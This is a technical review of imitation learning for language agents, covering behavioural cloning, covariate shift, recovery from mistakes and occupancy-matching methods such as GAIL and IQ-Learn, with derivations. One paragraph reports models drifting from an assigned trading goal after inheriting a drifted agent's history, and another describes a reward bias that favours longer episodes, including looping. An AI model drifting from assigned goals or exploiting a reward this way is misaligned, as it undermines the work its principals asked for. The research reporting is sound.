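
Li and colleagues found that BC raised the share of tasks on which their 4B learner submitted a patch from 52.1 to 97.6 percent. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, they classed 56 percent of the failed patches as wrong solutions, 24 percent as changes to the wrong file, and 20 percent as syntax or runtime errors. They report that loops made up 30.5 percent of the BC learner's failures without a patch, but only about 11 runs (2.4 percent of 466 tasks) ended that way. The same breakdown gives another category 0.5 percent, which is impossible with 11 runs, so the loop figure is best not used.

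A judge of this kind can label how a run ended more reliably than it can explain why. GPT-5 was given only the last 20 turns and had to choose a single category. If an agent misread the bug at turn 5 and began looping at turn 40, the judge would be shown only the looping. Earlier work with a similar procedure found that automated labels matched human ones 87 percent of the time, but a human reading the same 20 turns would also miss a mistake made before them.

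One of the published judgements concerns a bug in Django, a web framework. The agent correctly inferred where the fix was likely to go and opened two relevant files, then kept reopening them at different line ranges without editing anything. Covariate shift would explain this well, because a transcript full of file views is unlike anything the expert wrote and makes another file view more likely. But perhaps the model kept reading because it couldn't work out the fix. Claude's rescue of the yamllint run doesn't rule this out, since Claude may just be the better programmer.

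A run can succeed even if it contains a loop. Lauffer and colleagues collected coding runs that a 7B learner had started and a stronger model had taken over, and kept those that passed the project's tests. They then discarded 8.5 percent of these successful runs because the agent had repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers a mechanism for some of this repetition. Small models acting as agents tend to repeat a call that has just failed, and token-level measurements trace this to the wording of the failed call in the transcript, with the error message contributing much less. On this account, the agent is partly copying its own text, so each repetition makes the next more likely.

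### Errors planted in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a bad history makes a model act worse by writing the histories themselves. In their task, the model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between -99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, and adds it to a running total. The task is deliberately simple and requires no planning, and nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time.

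The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake couldn't lower the score by itself.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because the context was long. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and a larger model size didn't help. This comparison holds the model, the task and the length of the history fixed, so neither lack of ability nor context length explains the further drop. It is good evidence that a model's own mistakes, or what look like them, can make its next action worse.

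Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning, which may be why. Showing a non-reasoning model only its most recent turns also helped. Both remedies suit a running total, where nothing before the last answer matters, but an agent fixing a bug needs to remember what it has already tried. When told to check their earlier work, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the reasoning Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

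Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for runs in which earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. They estimate that this happened in 48 percent of failures on ALFWorld, 33 percent on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 20 percent on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These estimates come from reading annotations, and the researchers warn that deciding whether a step in such tasks is correct takes judgement.

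Stronger models can also drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) placed recent models in a simulated stock-trading job and tried to make them abandon their assigned goal. On their own, the models mostly kept to the goal, even under adversarial pressure. But many drifted when the transcript began with the actions of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

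Removing a mistake from an agent's history can make its later work worse if the mistake is still present in the environment, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze 319 runs in which an agent filling in a plan had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. Rewriting the transcript as if the agent had entered the right value all along lowered the share of upcoming entries that the models got right from 50 to 44 percent, because the plan still held the wrong value. A truthful note about the mistake, giving the right value, raised the share to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for an uninformative note of the same length.

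In Sinha and colleagues' experiment with sums, wrong answers existed only in the transcript, so a history without errors could only help. For most agents, a mistake also changes a file or a database, and the record of that mistake is the agent's best clue that something needs repair. Pakhomov and colleagues found a larger loss in a second experiment, which used everyday apps. When the transcript showed a successful database write that had not happened, the models completed 28 percent of the tasks, compared with 45 percent when it correctly showed a failure. An agent's transcript can therefore match a competent expert's even when the state of its environment does not.

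### Before and after a mistake

An agent with lower next-step accuracy may still recover and complete the task. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) argues that an overall success rate can't show whether recovery changed a particular run. It is therefore more useful to compare runs that continue from the same point.

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, came closest to this for mistakes that agents had actually made. They took 312 failures by 21 agents operating Android phones and used a language model to find the first error in each. They then restored the phone and transcript to just before the error and to just after it, and had other agents continue from each point. They did not tell these agents that the history was another agent's or that anything had gone wrong. The table gives the percentage of tasks these agents completed from each point, and from a clean start on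 the same tasks.

| Agent | Clean start | Just before the error | Just after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7 | 40.4 | 27.2 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 60.6 | 41.3 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0 | 36.9 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 61.5 |
| MobileRun | 79.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |

One wrong step made GUI-Owl-7B, a model specialised in operating screens, fail 41 of the 126 tasks it would otherwise have completed. Both columns use the same model and tasks, and the histories differ by only one action, so neither lack of ability nor context length can account for the loss. If anything, the comparison understates the damage, because an agent that resumes just before the error can still make the same error.

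GUI-Owl-7B lost even more, about 16 points, when it took over from another agent just before the error instead of starting fresh. The steps it inherited were supposedly correct, so the drop seems to come from the unfamiliar history itself. The evidence for this is weaker, though, because Lim and colleagues tuned their error-finder to avoid false alarms, and it may have missed earlier mistakes. In a smaller set of cases that people had checked by hand, the drop was only about 5 points.

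The stronger general models lost little or nothing. Gemini Flash 3.8 completed ten more of the 312 tasks after the error, but this is probably noise. The surrounding software also affects performance. MobileRun, which adds replanning to Gemini Flash 3.0, completed 67.0 percent of the tasks after the error, compared with 39.7 percent for the same model without MobileRun.

Reasoning helped less here than in the running sums. It raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success after the error from 32.1 to 42.6 percent but lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's from 46.8 to 39.7 percent. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B also did worse than the plain version after an error, but it was already much worse from a clean start (26.0 percent compared with 45.2), so that result has little to do with recovery.

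Early mistakes did more damage than late ones. Averaged over 18 agents, undoing an error made after three or fewer steps raised success by 8.8 points, compared with 3.4 points for an error made after seven or more. This fits the reasoning behind the quadratic bound, in which an early departure from the expert leaves more turns that can go wrong.

Agents also recover without anyone's help. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, catalogued 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents using desktop software and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them, often within a few steps. Three models corrected 46 to 66 percent of their errors on desktop tasks, and GPT-5 corrected 33 percent of its errors on the web. The quadratic bound assumes no recovery, which is clearly too pessimistic for agents like these, although 678 errors remained unresolved when the runs ended. Recovery also correlated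 with finishing the task, but it may not be the cause, because hard tasks make both uncorrected errors and failure more likely.

Few of these results concern a cloned learner recovering from its own mistakes. Lim and colleagues did test a version of UI-TARS, another screen-operating model, that its developers had trained by supervised fine-tuning. It completed 19.2 percent of the tasks from a clean start and 13.5 percent after another agent's error, but showed no drop on the hand-checked cases. In the nine hand-checked cases of an agent's own errors that the researchers could replay exactly, Qwen3-VL-4B recovered from none and two other agents recovered from three each, but nine cases are too few to draw conclusions from. A proper test of covariate shift in coding agents would restore the code and transcript to just before and just after a cloned learner's own first mistake, then let that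 learner continue from each point.

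## How occupancy matching works

The behavioural cloning loss does not train an agent to recover from its mistakes. Researchers in robotics and control worked on this problem long before anyone trained language agents, and one of their solutions was occupancy matching, in which the learner aims to visit the same states, and take the same actions there, as often as the expert does. In robotics and control tasks, the state is usually a short list of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, and an agent that leaves a state can return to it.

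### Matching feature expectations

People can often demonstrate a task more easily than they can write down what they are trying to achieve. A driver, for instance, weighs safe distances against speed and lane changes without knowing the exact weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane, and the weights $w$ are unknown. A policy's expected return is then

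$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which measure how often each feature occurs, with later turns counting for less. If the learner's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its return is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for any reward weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. When $\epsilon$ is small, the learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert without anyone finding out the weights. Feature expectations summarise the occupancy measure, and with a separate feature for every state-action pair they would equal it, apart from normalisation.

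Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and planning for it. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every collected policy by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. When the margin falls below $\epsilon$, some mixture of the collected policies matches the expert to within $\epsilon$.

They tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. The learner came close to the expert's score after a few demonstrations (recorded runs of the expert). A learner that copied the expert in squares the expert had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. Their guarantee is much weaker than the result they observed, since it requires about 100,000 demonstrations to come within 10 percent of the maximum return with 95 percent confidence.

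This comparison favours feature matching, because the feature-matching learner knew exactly how the grid responds to every move and its features were the regions that determined the reward. The BC learner also moved at random in unvisited squares, whereas a neural network trained by BC would generalise to them.

In a second test, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. In that style, the researcher spent about 12 percent of the time in collision and the learned policy about 13 percent, so occupancy matching reproduces an expert's bad habits as faithfully as good ones.

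### Adversarial imitation

If the features leave out something that matters, a learner can match the expert on all of them and still perform badly. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network trained to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's.

They first proved that inferring a reward from demonstrations, and then training a policy on that reward, amounts to choosing a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. With no restriction on the reward, the two occupancy measures would have to be identical. That would be a mistake with limited data, because it would forbid every state-action pair that happens to be missing from the demonstrations. GAIL therefore uses a softer measure of closeness. Its training loop has five steps:

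1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's pairs from the expert's. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\log D(s,a)$, which is high when the pair looks like the expert's.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, which credits an action with the rewards that follow it as well as its own. Ho and Ermon kept each update small because the gradient estimates are noisy.
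5. Return to step 1 and collect new rollouts, since the updated policy has a new occupancy measure.

Leaving out an optional bonus for randomness in the policy, the two networks are playing the game

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_E}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

The best possible discriminator is $D = d^{\pi}/(d^{\pi}+d^{\pi_E})$. Substituting this into the formula gives, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures,

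$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi_E}\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(d^{\pi}+d^{\pi_E}).$$

It is zero when the occupancy measures are equal and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, even if the learner does things the expert never did.

### Getting back on the road

Suppose a car is either on the road or on the verge. The expert always drives straight and never leaves the road. When the learner is on the road, it drives straight 90 percent of the time and otherwise swerves onto the verge, where on each turn it either steers back or carries on. The table compares three such learners, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no limit on the number of turns.

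| Chance of steering back | BC loss | Discounted share of time on the road | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.53 | 0.230 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.86 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.92 | 0.065 |

The BC loss is the same for all three learners because the expert's data contain no examples from the verge. The divergence between occupancy measures falls by almost three quarters from the first learner to the last.

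The reward in step 3 shows how training would produce this improvement. For the learner in the middle row, an ideal discriminator gives driving straight on the road a reward of 0.83 and everything else zero. Steering back earns no immediate reward, but it puts the car where it can earn 0.83 on the next turn. With discounted future rewards included, steering back is worth 5.8 and carrying on is worth 4.7, so the policy update makes steering back more likely.

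This works only if the road is the same state after the excursion as before it. The learner also has to try steering back, or have some other way to predict where steering back leads.

The choice of divergence also matters. Each of the three learners spends some time where the expert never goes, so reverse KL and chi-squared would be infinite for all of them, and an exact penalty of either kind could not rank them. In practice, this problem is less severe because a trained discriminator gives finite rewards.

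### One Q-function in place of two networks

Adversarial training is unstable because each network must adapt as the other changes. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) tuned and compared a range of imitation methods in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* and recommended considering non-adversarial ones first. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) proposed a non-adversarial method, *IQ-Learn*, that trains a single function. Cundy and Ermon later adapted it to language models in *SequenceMatch*.

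A Q-function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. IQ-Learn uses a "soft" version, which includes a bonus for keeping the policy random. It determines the policy:

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_Q(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

The same function also determines a reward, since the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$:

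$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

GAIL needs one network for the policy and another for the reward, but here both follow from $Q$. In the version Garg and colleagues used most, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_E}}\!\left[r_Q(s,a) - \frac{r_Q(s,a)^2}{4\alpha}\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)].$$

The first term raises the reward on the expert's state-action pairs, while the square, whose strength depends on $\alpha$, stops it from growing without limit. The second term lowers the most that any policy could earn from the start, which discourages high rewards elsewhere. Maximising the whole expression is equivalent to minimising a chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, plus a term that favours random policies. When $Q$ is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, the objective has a single peak, and there is no opponent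 to keep up with. (For continuous actions, such as motor forces, Garg and colleagues still trained a separate policy network, but it works towards the same solution as $Q$ instead of against it.)

With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn reached 93 to 100 percent of the expert's score on five simulated robots. On the hardest, a humanoid, it scored 5,227 compared with the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. Ho and Ermon had reported expert-level performance for GAIL on a humanoid, so the size of this gap probably depends a lot on the setup.

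IQ-Learn has a weakness in the car example that GAIL does not. The start state and all the expert's data are on the road, so the objective contains no Q-value for the verge. The online version of IQ-Learn collects the learner's own rollouts, but it uses them only to estimate the second term, whose exact value is the same whichever policy's visits are used. With a table of Q-values, the objective would therefore provide no more training in steering back than the BC loss does. This is the same problem as the infinite chi-squared penalty. A neural network may still learn something useful about the verge from similar states, and Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn performed well when they changed the starting states.

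### Error bounds

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared how far BC and GAIL can fall short of the expert. They considered tasks without an end, for which $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective horizon, so a discount factor of 0.98 corresponds to about 50 turns. Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward per turn. If the forward KL between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities averages at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$ over the expert's states, then

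$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt2\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}.$$

This is the infinite-horizon counterpart of Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, and Xu and colleagues give an example where the quadratic growth occurs.

For occupancy matching, the argument is shorter. A policy's return is its average reward under its occupancy measure, multiplied by the effective horizon. If the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures is at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{occ}}$, it follows that

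$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\left|d^{\pi_E}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\right| \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt2\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{occ}}}.$$

The occupancy bound has one fewer factor of the horizon, but the two errors measure different things. The BC error is measured only on the expert's states, so its bound has to allow for the drift that can follow. The occupancy error already includes that drift, so it is harder to make small. Xu and colleagues state that their result does not mean that GAIL is better than BC overall.

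In the car example, with a reward of 1 for each turn the car is on the road, the expert's return is 10. The learner that never steers back falls 4.7 short, and the one that always does falls 0.8 short. The BC bound on this shortfall is 92 for both learners, while the occupancy bound is 13.6 for the first and 7.2 for the second. Only the occupancy bound is lower for the learner that recovers, but both bounds are far too high to be useful as predictions.

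Xu and colleagues also give bounds for limited data. For a deterministic expert that the learner can represent, the BC bound is inversely proportional to the number of state-action pairs but still grows with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues count complete runs instead, and the bound then grows roughly linearly with the horizon because a longer run supplies more pairs.

The GAIL bound for limited data requires that some weighted combination of the possible discriminators can represent the true reward. A richer set of discriminators can detect more differences between learner and expert, but needs more data to avoid detecting accidental ones. If the only discriminator gave every pair the same score, the learner would appear to match the expert perfectly whatever it did.

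### Evidence from control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, even with the fewest demonstrations. BC never got above 60 percent on the humanoid, but with enough data it did reasonably well on four other walking and running tasks. On Reacher, where a simple arm has to touch a target, BC needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

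Xu and colleagues gave each method three demonstrations of three simulated tasks and varied the discount factor. BC fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew, consistent with their bounds, but it was competitive when given many demonstrations.

GAIL uses a different divergence from BC and also matches the expert's states, and either difference could explain its better results. To separate the two effects, Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, which matches occupancy measures using forward KL. They concluded that matching the expert's states contributes most to the advantage over BC.

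Other researchers consider the choice of divergence more important. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that both BC and GAIL can blend two good ways of doing a task into a bad one. For example, if a driver passes obstacles sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the learner may go straight ahead. They recommend reverse KL, which favours choosing one side. The two findings are compatible because Ke and colleagues consider experts with several distinct ways of acting.

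In the largest study of these methods, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Rescaling the numbers in the state, which papers often barely mention, frequently made more difference than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. FAIRL did much worse than the other methods tested, mainly because it worked badly with the more data-efficient reinforcement learning algorithms.

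Some of the success that Orsini and colleagues examined came from a bias in GAIL's reward rather than from imitation. The reward is always positive, so a learner can get more of it by making the episode last longer. In five of the ten tasks, an episode ended early if the robot fell over or dropped what it was holding, and longer episodes went with better performance. GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the incentive for long episodes. The same bias could harm a language agent, because going round in loops also makes its episodes longer.

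A reward that corresponds to reverse KL worked best when the demonstrations came from a trained policy, but GAIL's reward did better when they came from humans. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded. Their human demonstrators could stop when they considered the task done, but the learner always had to act for 200 steps, so it could not match them exactly. An unbounded penalty for such unavoidable differences may do more harm than good. The study had human data for only two tasks, both involving a robot hand, but a small language model imitating a much larger one may also be unable to match it exactly.

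### Why the learner has to act

An occupancy measure depends on the environment as well as on the policy. Visits to a state come either from starting there or from earlier visits to other states:

$$\sum_a d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,d^{\pi}(s',a'),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The transition probabilities $P$ have to come from somewhere. Abbeel and Ng could compute with them directly, and GAIL samples them by running the learner. The expert's data reveal them only for actions that the expert took.

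GAIL therefore needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon needed about as much interaction to imitate their experts as to train those experts from the true reward. They point out that with a method like DAgger, the learner can ask the expert which action to take, whereas with GAIL it has to find out by exploring. They hoped that starting from a BC-trained policy would speed up learning, but Orsini and colleagues found that this helped very little. The BC policy usually got worse at first, because the networks used to evaluate it started with random weights.

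In 2020 Kostrikov and colleagues proposed ValueDICE, which appeared to avoid the need for interaction. It starts from the reverse KL between occupancy measures, written as

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\pi_E}) = \min_x\; \log\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_E}}\!\left[e^{x(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[x(s,a)].$$

Only the last term requires the learner's own visits. ValueDICE replaces $x(s,a)$ with the difference between a function's value at one step and its discounted expected value at the next. Summed over a run, these differences cancel except for the function's value at the start, so the expert's data and the starting states are enough to estimate the whole expression. With a single demonstration and no interaction, ValueDICE beat BC on several simulated robots.

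Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, argue that this offline version loses the benefit of occupancy matching because it evaluates the policy only in states that appear in the expert's data and gives no guidance elsewhere. They also argue that it can reduce to BC, but they prove this only in restricted cases. When each state has a separate table entry and $\gamma = 0$, the BC policy is an optimal solution to ValueDICE's objective. This is unsurprising, since setting $\gamma = 0$ ignores the future.

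The second proof concerns a different method that minimises the sum of absolute differences between occupancy measures. It shows that BC is optimal given a single demonstration, provided that the policy acts at random in every state missing from the data. This condition assumes that the policy cannot learn to recover after reaching such a state. For ValueDICE itself with $\gamma > 0$, and for other adversarial methods, the reduction to BC is a conjecture.

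The broader point is convincing even without a general proof. In the car example, nothing in the expert's data shows that steering back from the verge leads to the road, and rearranging the formula cannot supply that fact. A language model may have learned in pretraining that a "back" button returns to the previous page, but training with an offline loss provides no way to check whether it does so on a particular website.

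If the offline method gives no guidance off the expert's path, its advantage over BC must have another cause. Li, Xu and colleagues found that BC did well early in training and then overfitted. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, BC matched ValueDICE and came close to the expert. ValueDICE already included a penalty of this general kind and did poorly without one.

The offline version of IQ-Learn can be understood in the same way. Garg and colleagues estimate both terms of their objective from the expert's data, which turns training into minimising

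$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_E}}[\log \pi_Q(a \mid s)] + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_E}}\!\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right].$$

The first term is the BC loss, and the second is a penalty that links the values of consecutive states in the demonstrations. This version outperformed plain BC on three simple control tasks. The penalty evidently helps, but it too applies only to states in the demonstrations.

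Li, Xu and colleagues also explain why BC had looked weak in earlier comparisons. Ho and Ermon, among others, had trained it on scattered state-action pairs from each demonstration, which left gaps in the expert's path. When trained on a single complete demonstration, BC nearly matched the expert. The simulated robots respond almost deterministically and always start in nearly the same position, so a learner that copies the expert's actions stays in states it has seen. Language agents usually train on complete transcripts too, and many of their tools respond predictably, but each new task starts with an instruction that may be unlike any in the expert's data.

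## What an occupancy constraint does when the state is the whole transcript

Occupancy matching helps a robot recover because the robot can return to a state it has left. Each turn only adds text to a language agent's transcript, so if the transcript is the state, no action leads back to an earlier one. The possible states form a tree with the instruction at the root. Each combination of action and reply starts a new branch, and exactly one path leads to each state.

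Dropping old web pages from the agent's input doesn't change this if its own responses stay, because a wrong click is one of them.

On a tree, the KL divergence between two occupancy measures is a weighted sum of the differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Behavioural cloning and ordinary action constraints already use those differences.

### From occupancy measures to single turns

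The derivation needs only the definition of the occupancy measure for a fixed horizon $T$. Because one path leads to each transcript, the probability that a policy $\pi$ reaches $s_t$ and then takes $a_t$ is a single product:

$$\Pr(s_t, a_t \mid \pi) = P(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\prod_{k=0}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid s_k).$$

For a second policy $\pi'$ in the same environment, the factors $P$ are the same. The weight $w_t$ in the occupancy measure is the same too, since a transcript determines its own turn number. All of these cancel in the ratio, which leaves

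$$\log\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi'}(s_t,a_t)} = \sum_{k=0}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi'(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over everything $\pi$ visits. The term for turn $t$ appears in the sum for that turn and for every later one, so it collects the weights $w_t + \dots + w_{T-1}$. Therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\pi'}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} W_t\;\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad W_t = \frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

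No page could recur in the first section's three-turn shopping task, so the formula applies there too. The occupancy constraint's factor of 3/7 in that task was $W_1$ for $\gamma = 1/2$ and $T = 3$.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove the infinite-horizon case for a language model that treats each token as an action. The weight is then $\gamma^t$. An ordinary action constraint also weights turns in proportion to $\gamma^t$, so over an infinite horizon the two constraints differ only in strength. Their proof assumes a deterministic environment, but by the cancellation above, the result also holds for random replies as long as the transcript records them. If the state is the whole transcript and the divergence is KL, the constraints still differ only in how they weight the turns, even when language models hold long conversations or use tools. Laidlaw and colleagues predict that the two kinds of constraint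 will behave differently in those settings.

### What is left of the constraint

With the expert as $\pi$ and the learner as $\pi'$, the formula gives the forward KL. Up to a constant, it is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}_E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} W_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

which is the behavioural cloning loss with a weight on each turn. Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, reach a matching result for text generation by another route. As the bonus for randomness in their loss shrinks to zero, the KL version becomes likelihood training with weights $\gamma^t$, provided the model cannot delete text.

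Expert transcripts are enough to compute this loss, so the learner no longer has to act during training. But the loss covers only states the expert reached, so it trains recovery no better than BC does. The table shows the weights for a 50-turn task.

| Turn | BC | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $t = 10$ | 1 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
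| $t = 25$ | 1 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| $t = 49$ | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

Early actions get more weight because they are part of every later transcript. A learner that can match the expert everywhere learns the same policy under any positive weights, so the weights matter only when it has to match the expert less well on some turns to match it better on others. Favouring early turns then makes some sense, since early mistakes did more damage in the experiments on Android phones. But it also gives less weight to late turns, where cloned coding agents were furthest from their expert. DMPO, covered in the next section, uses the same weights.

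*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) splits the forward KL into the usual likelihood term and a term that compares the states the expert and learner visit. It presents the state term as what occupancy matching adds to likelihood training. On a tree, however, the state term consists of action differences from earlier turns. Of the total weight $W_t$ on turn $t$, the likelihood term contributes $w_t$ and the state term contributes $W_t - w_t$.

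Reverse KL takes the learner's distribution as its first argument, so it averages over states the learner reaches. This makes it an action penalty on those states, much like the one used in on-policy distillation. Its advantage over BC is that those states include the aftermath of the learner's mistakes. It rewards the learner for acting in those states as the reference model would given the same transcript, so it teaches recovery only if the reference model can recover.

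The learner can also lower a reverse KL penalty by steering towards transcripts in which it already agrees with the reference model, whether or not the task is going well. For example, two models that both tend to reread files will agree closely in a transcript full of file views.

### Pressing "back"

Suppose a shopping agent has five turns. The expert searches, opens the right product, buys it, and spends the last two turns on the order page. The learner does the same, except that on the results page it opens the wrong product one time in ten. After this mistake, one version of the learner buys the wrong product and stays on that order page. Another presses "back" and chooses again, with the same one-in-ten chance of a mistake.

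If the state is the current page, "back" leads to the results page, which the expert visits in every run. If the state is the whole transcript, "back" leads to a history in which the agent opened a wrong product and returned, and buying leads to one in which it bought the wrong product. The expert has produced neither history. The table shows the divergence between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures, with all five turns weighted equally.

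| State | After the wrong click | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current page | buys | 0.084 | 0.029 |
| Current page | goes back | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| Whole transcript | buys | 0.084 | 0.029 |
| Whole transcript | goes back | 0.084 | 0.029 |

Going back nearly halves both divergences when the state is the page, but changes neither when the state is the whole transcript. The transcript divergences stay the same even though one learner completes almost every task and the other fails one task in ten.

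The Jensen-Shannon column shows that the problem is not limited to KL. Once the learner has done something the expert never does, every later state lies outside the expert's data. Divergences that depend only on the ratio of the learner's and expert's probabilities, including KL in both directions, chi-squared and Jensen-Shannon, measure the total probability the learner gives those states, regardless of how it is spread among them. Some of these divergences are infinite here, but none distinguishes the two learners.

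Shi and colleagues define the state as the whole transcript, so a learner that leaves the expert's path cannot return to it, although they expect their constraint to lead it back.

Wulfmeier and colleagues saw a sign of the same limitation in practice when they trained a small language model, T5-base, to solve school maths problems using a version of IQ-Learn. Mixing in the model's own attempts during training made its answers considerably more varied but hardly more accurate. They argue, with support from toy experiments, that this is because a model that only appends text cannot exactly undo a mistake, so it has little to learn from its own bad attempts. They propose giving language models actions that let them recover from mistakes.

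### Divergences that do not split into turns

An occupancy constraint works better if the expert sometimes makes the learner's mistake. Suppose the expert opens the wrong product in 1 percent of runs and always goes back. The expert's distribution then includes that transcript, and every divergence in the table favours the learner that goes back. BC would favour it too, but would give the situation a weight of only 1 percent, while a divergence averaged over the learner's visits would give it ten times as much.

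The choice of divergence matters here because only KL turns the product of ratios into a sum, while chi-squared leaves the ratios multiplied. If the learner's chi-squared divergence from the expert were 0.1 at every turn, regardless of the history, the divergence over complete 50-turn runs would be $1.1^{50}-1$, or about 116, compared with 5 if the per-turn values were added.

Unlike a per-turn KL penalty, chi-squared therefore penalizes an unusual action more when it follows other unusual actions. This puts the most pressure on transcripts that have already drifted, which is where covariate shift would do its damage. But it still pushes the agent to do what the expert would do in that same transcript. If the expert's probabilities there are unknown, the training method has to estimate them, and the enormous ratios make the estimates noisy.

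### SequenceMatch

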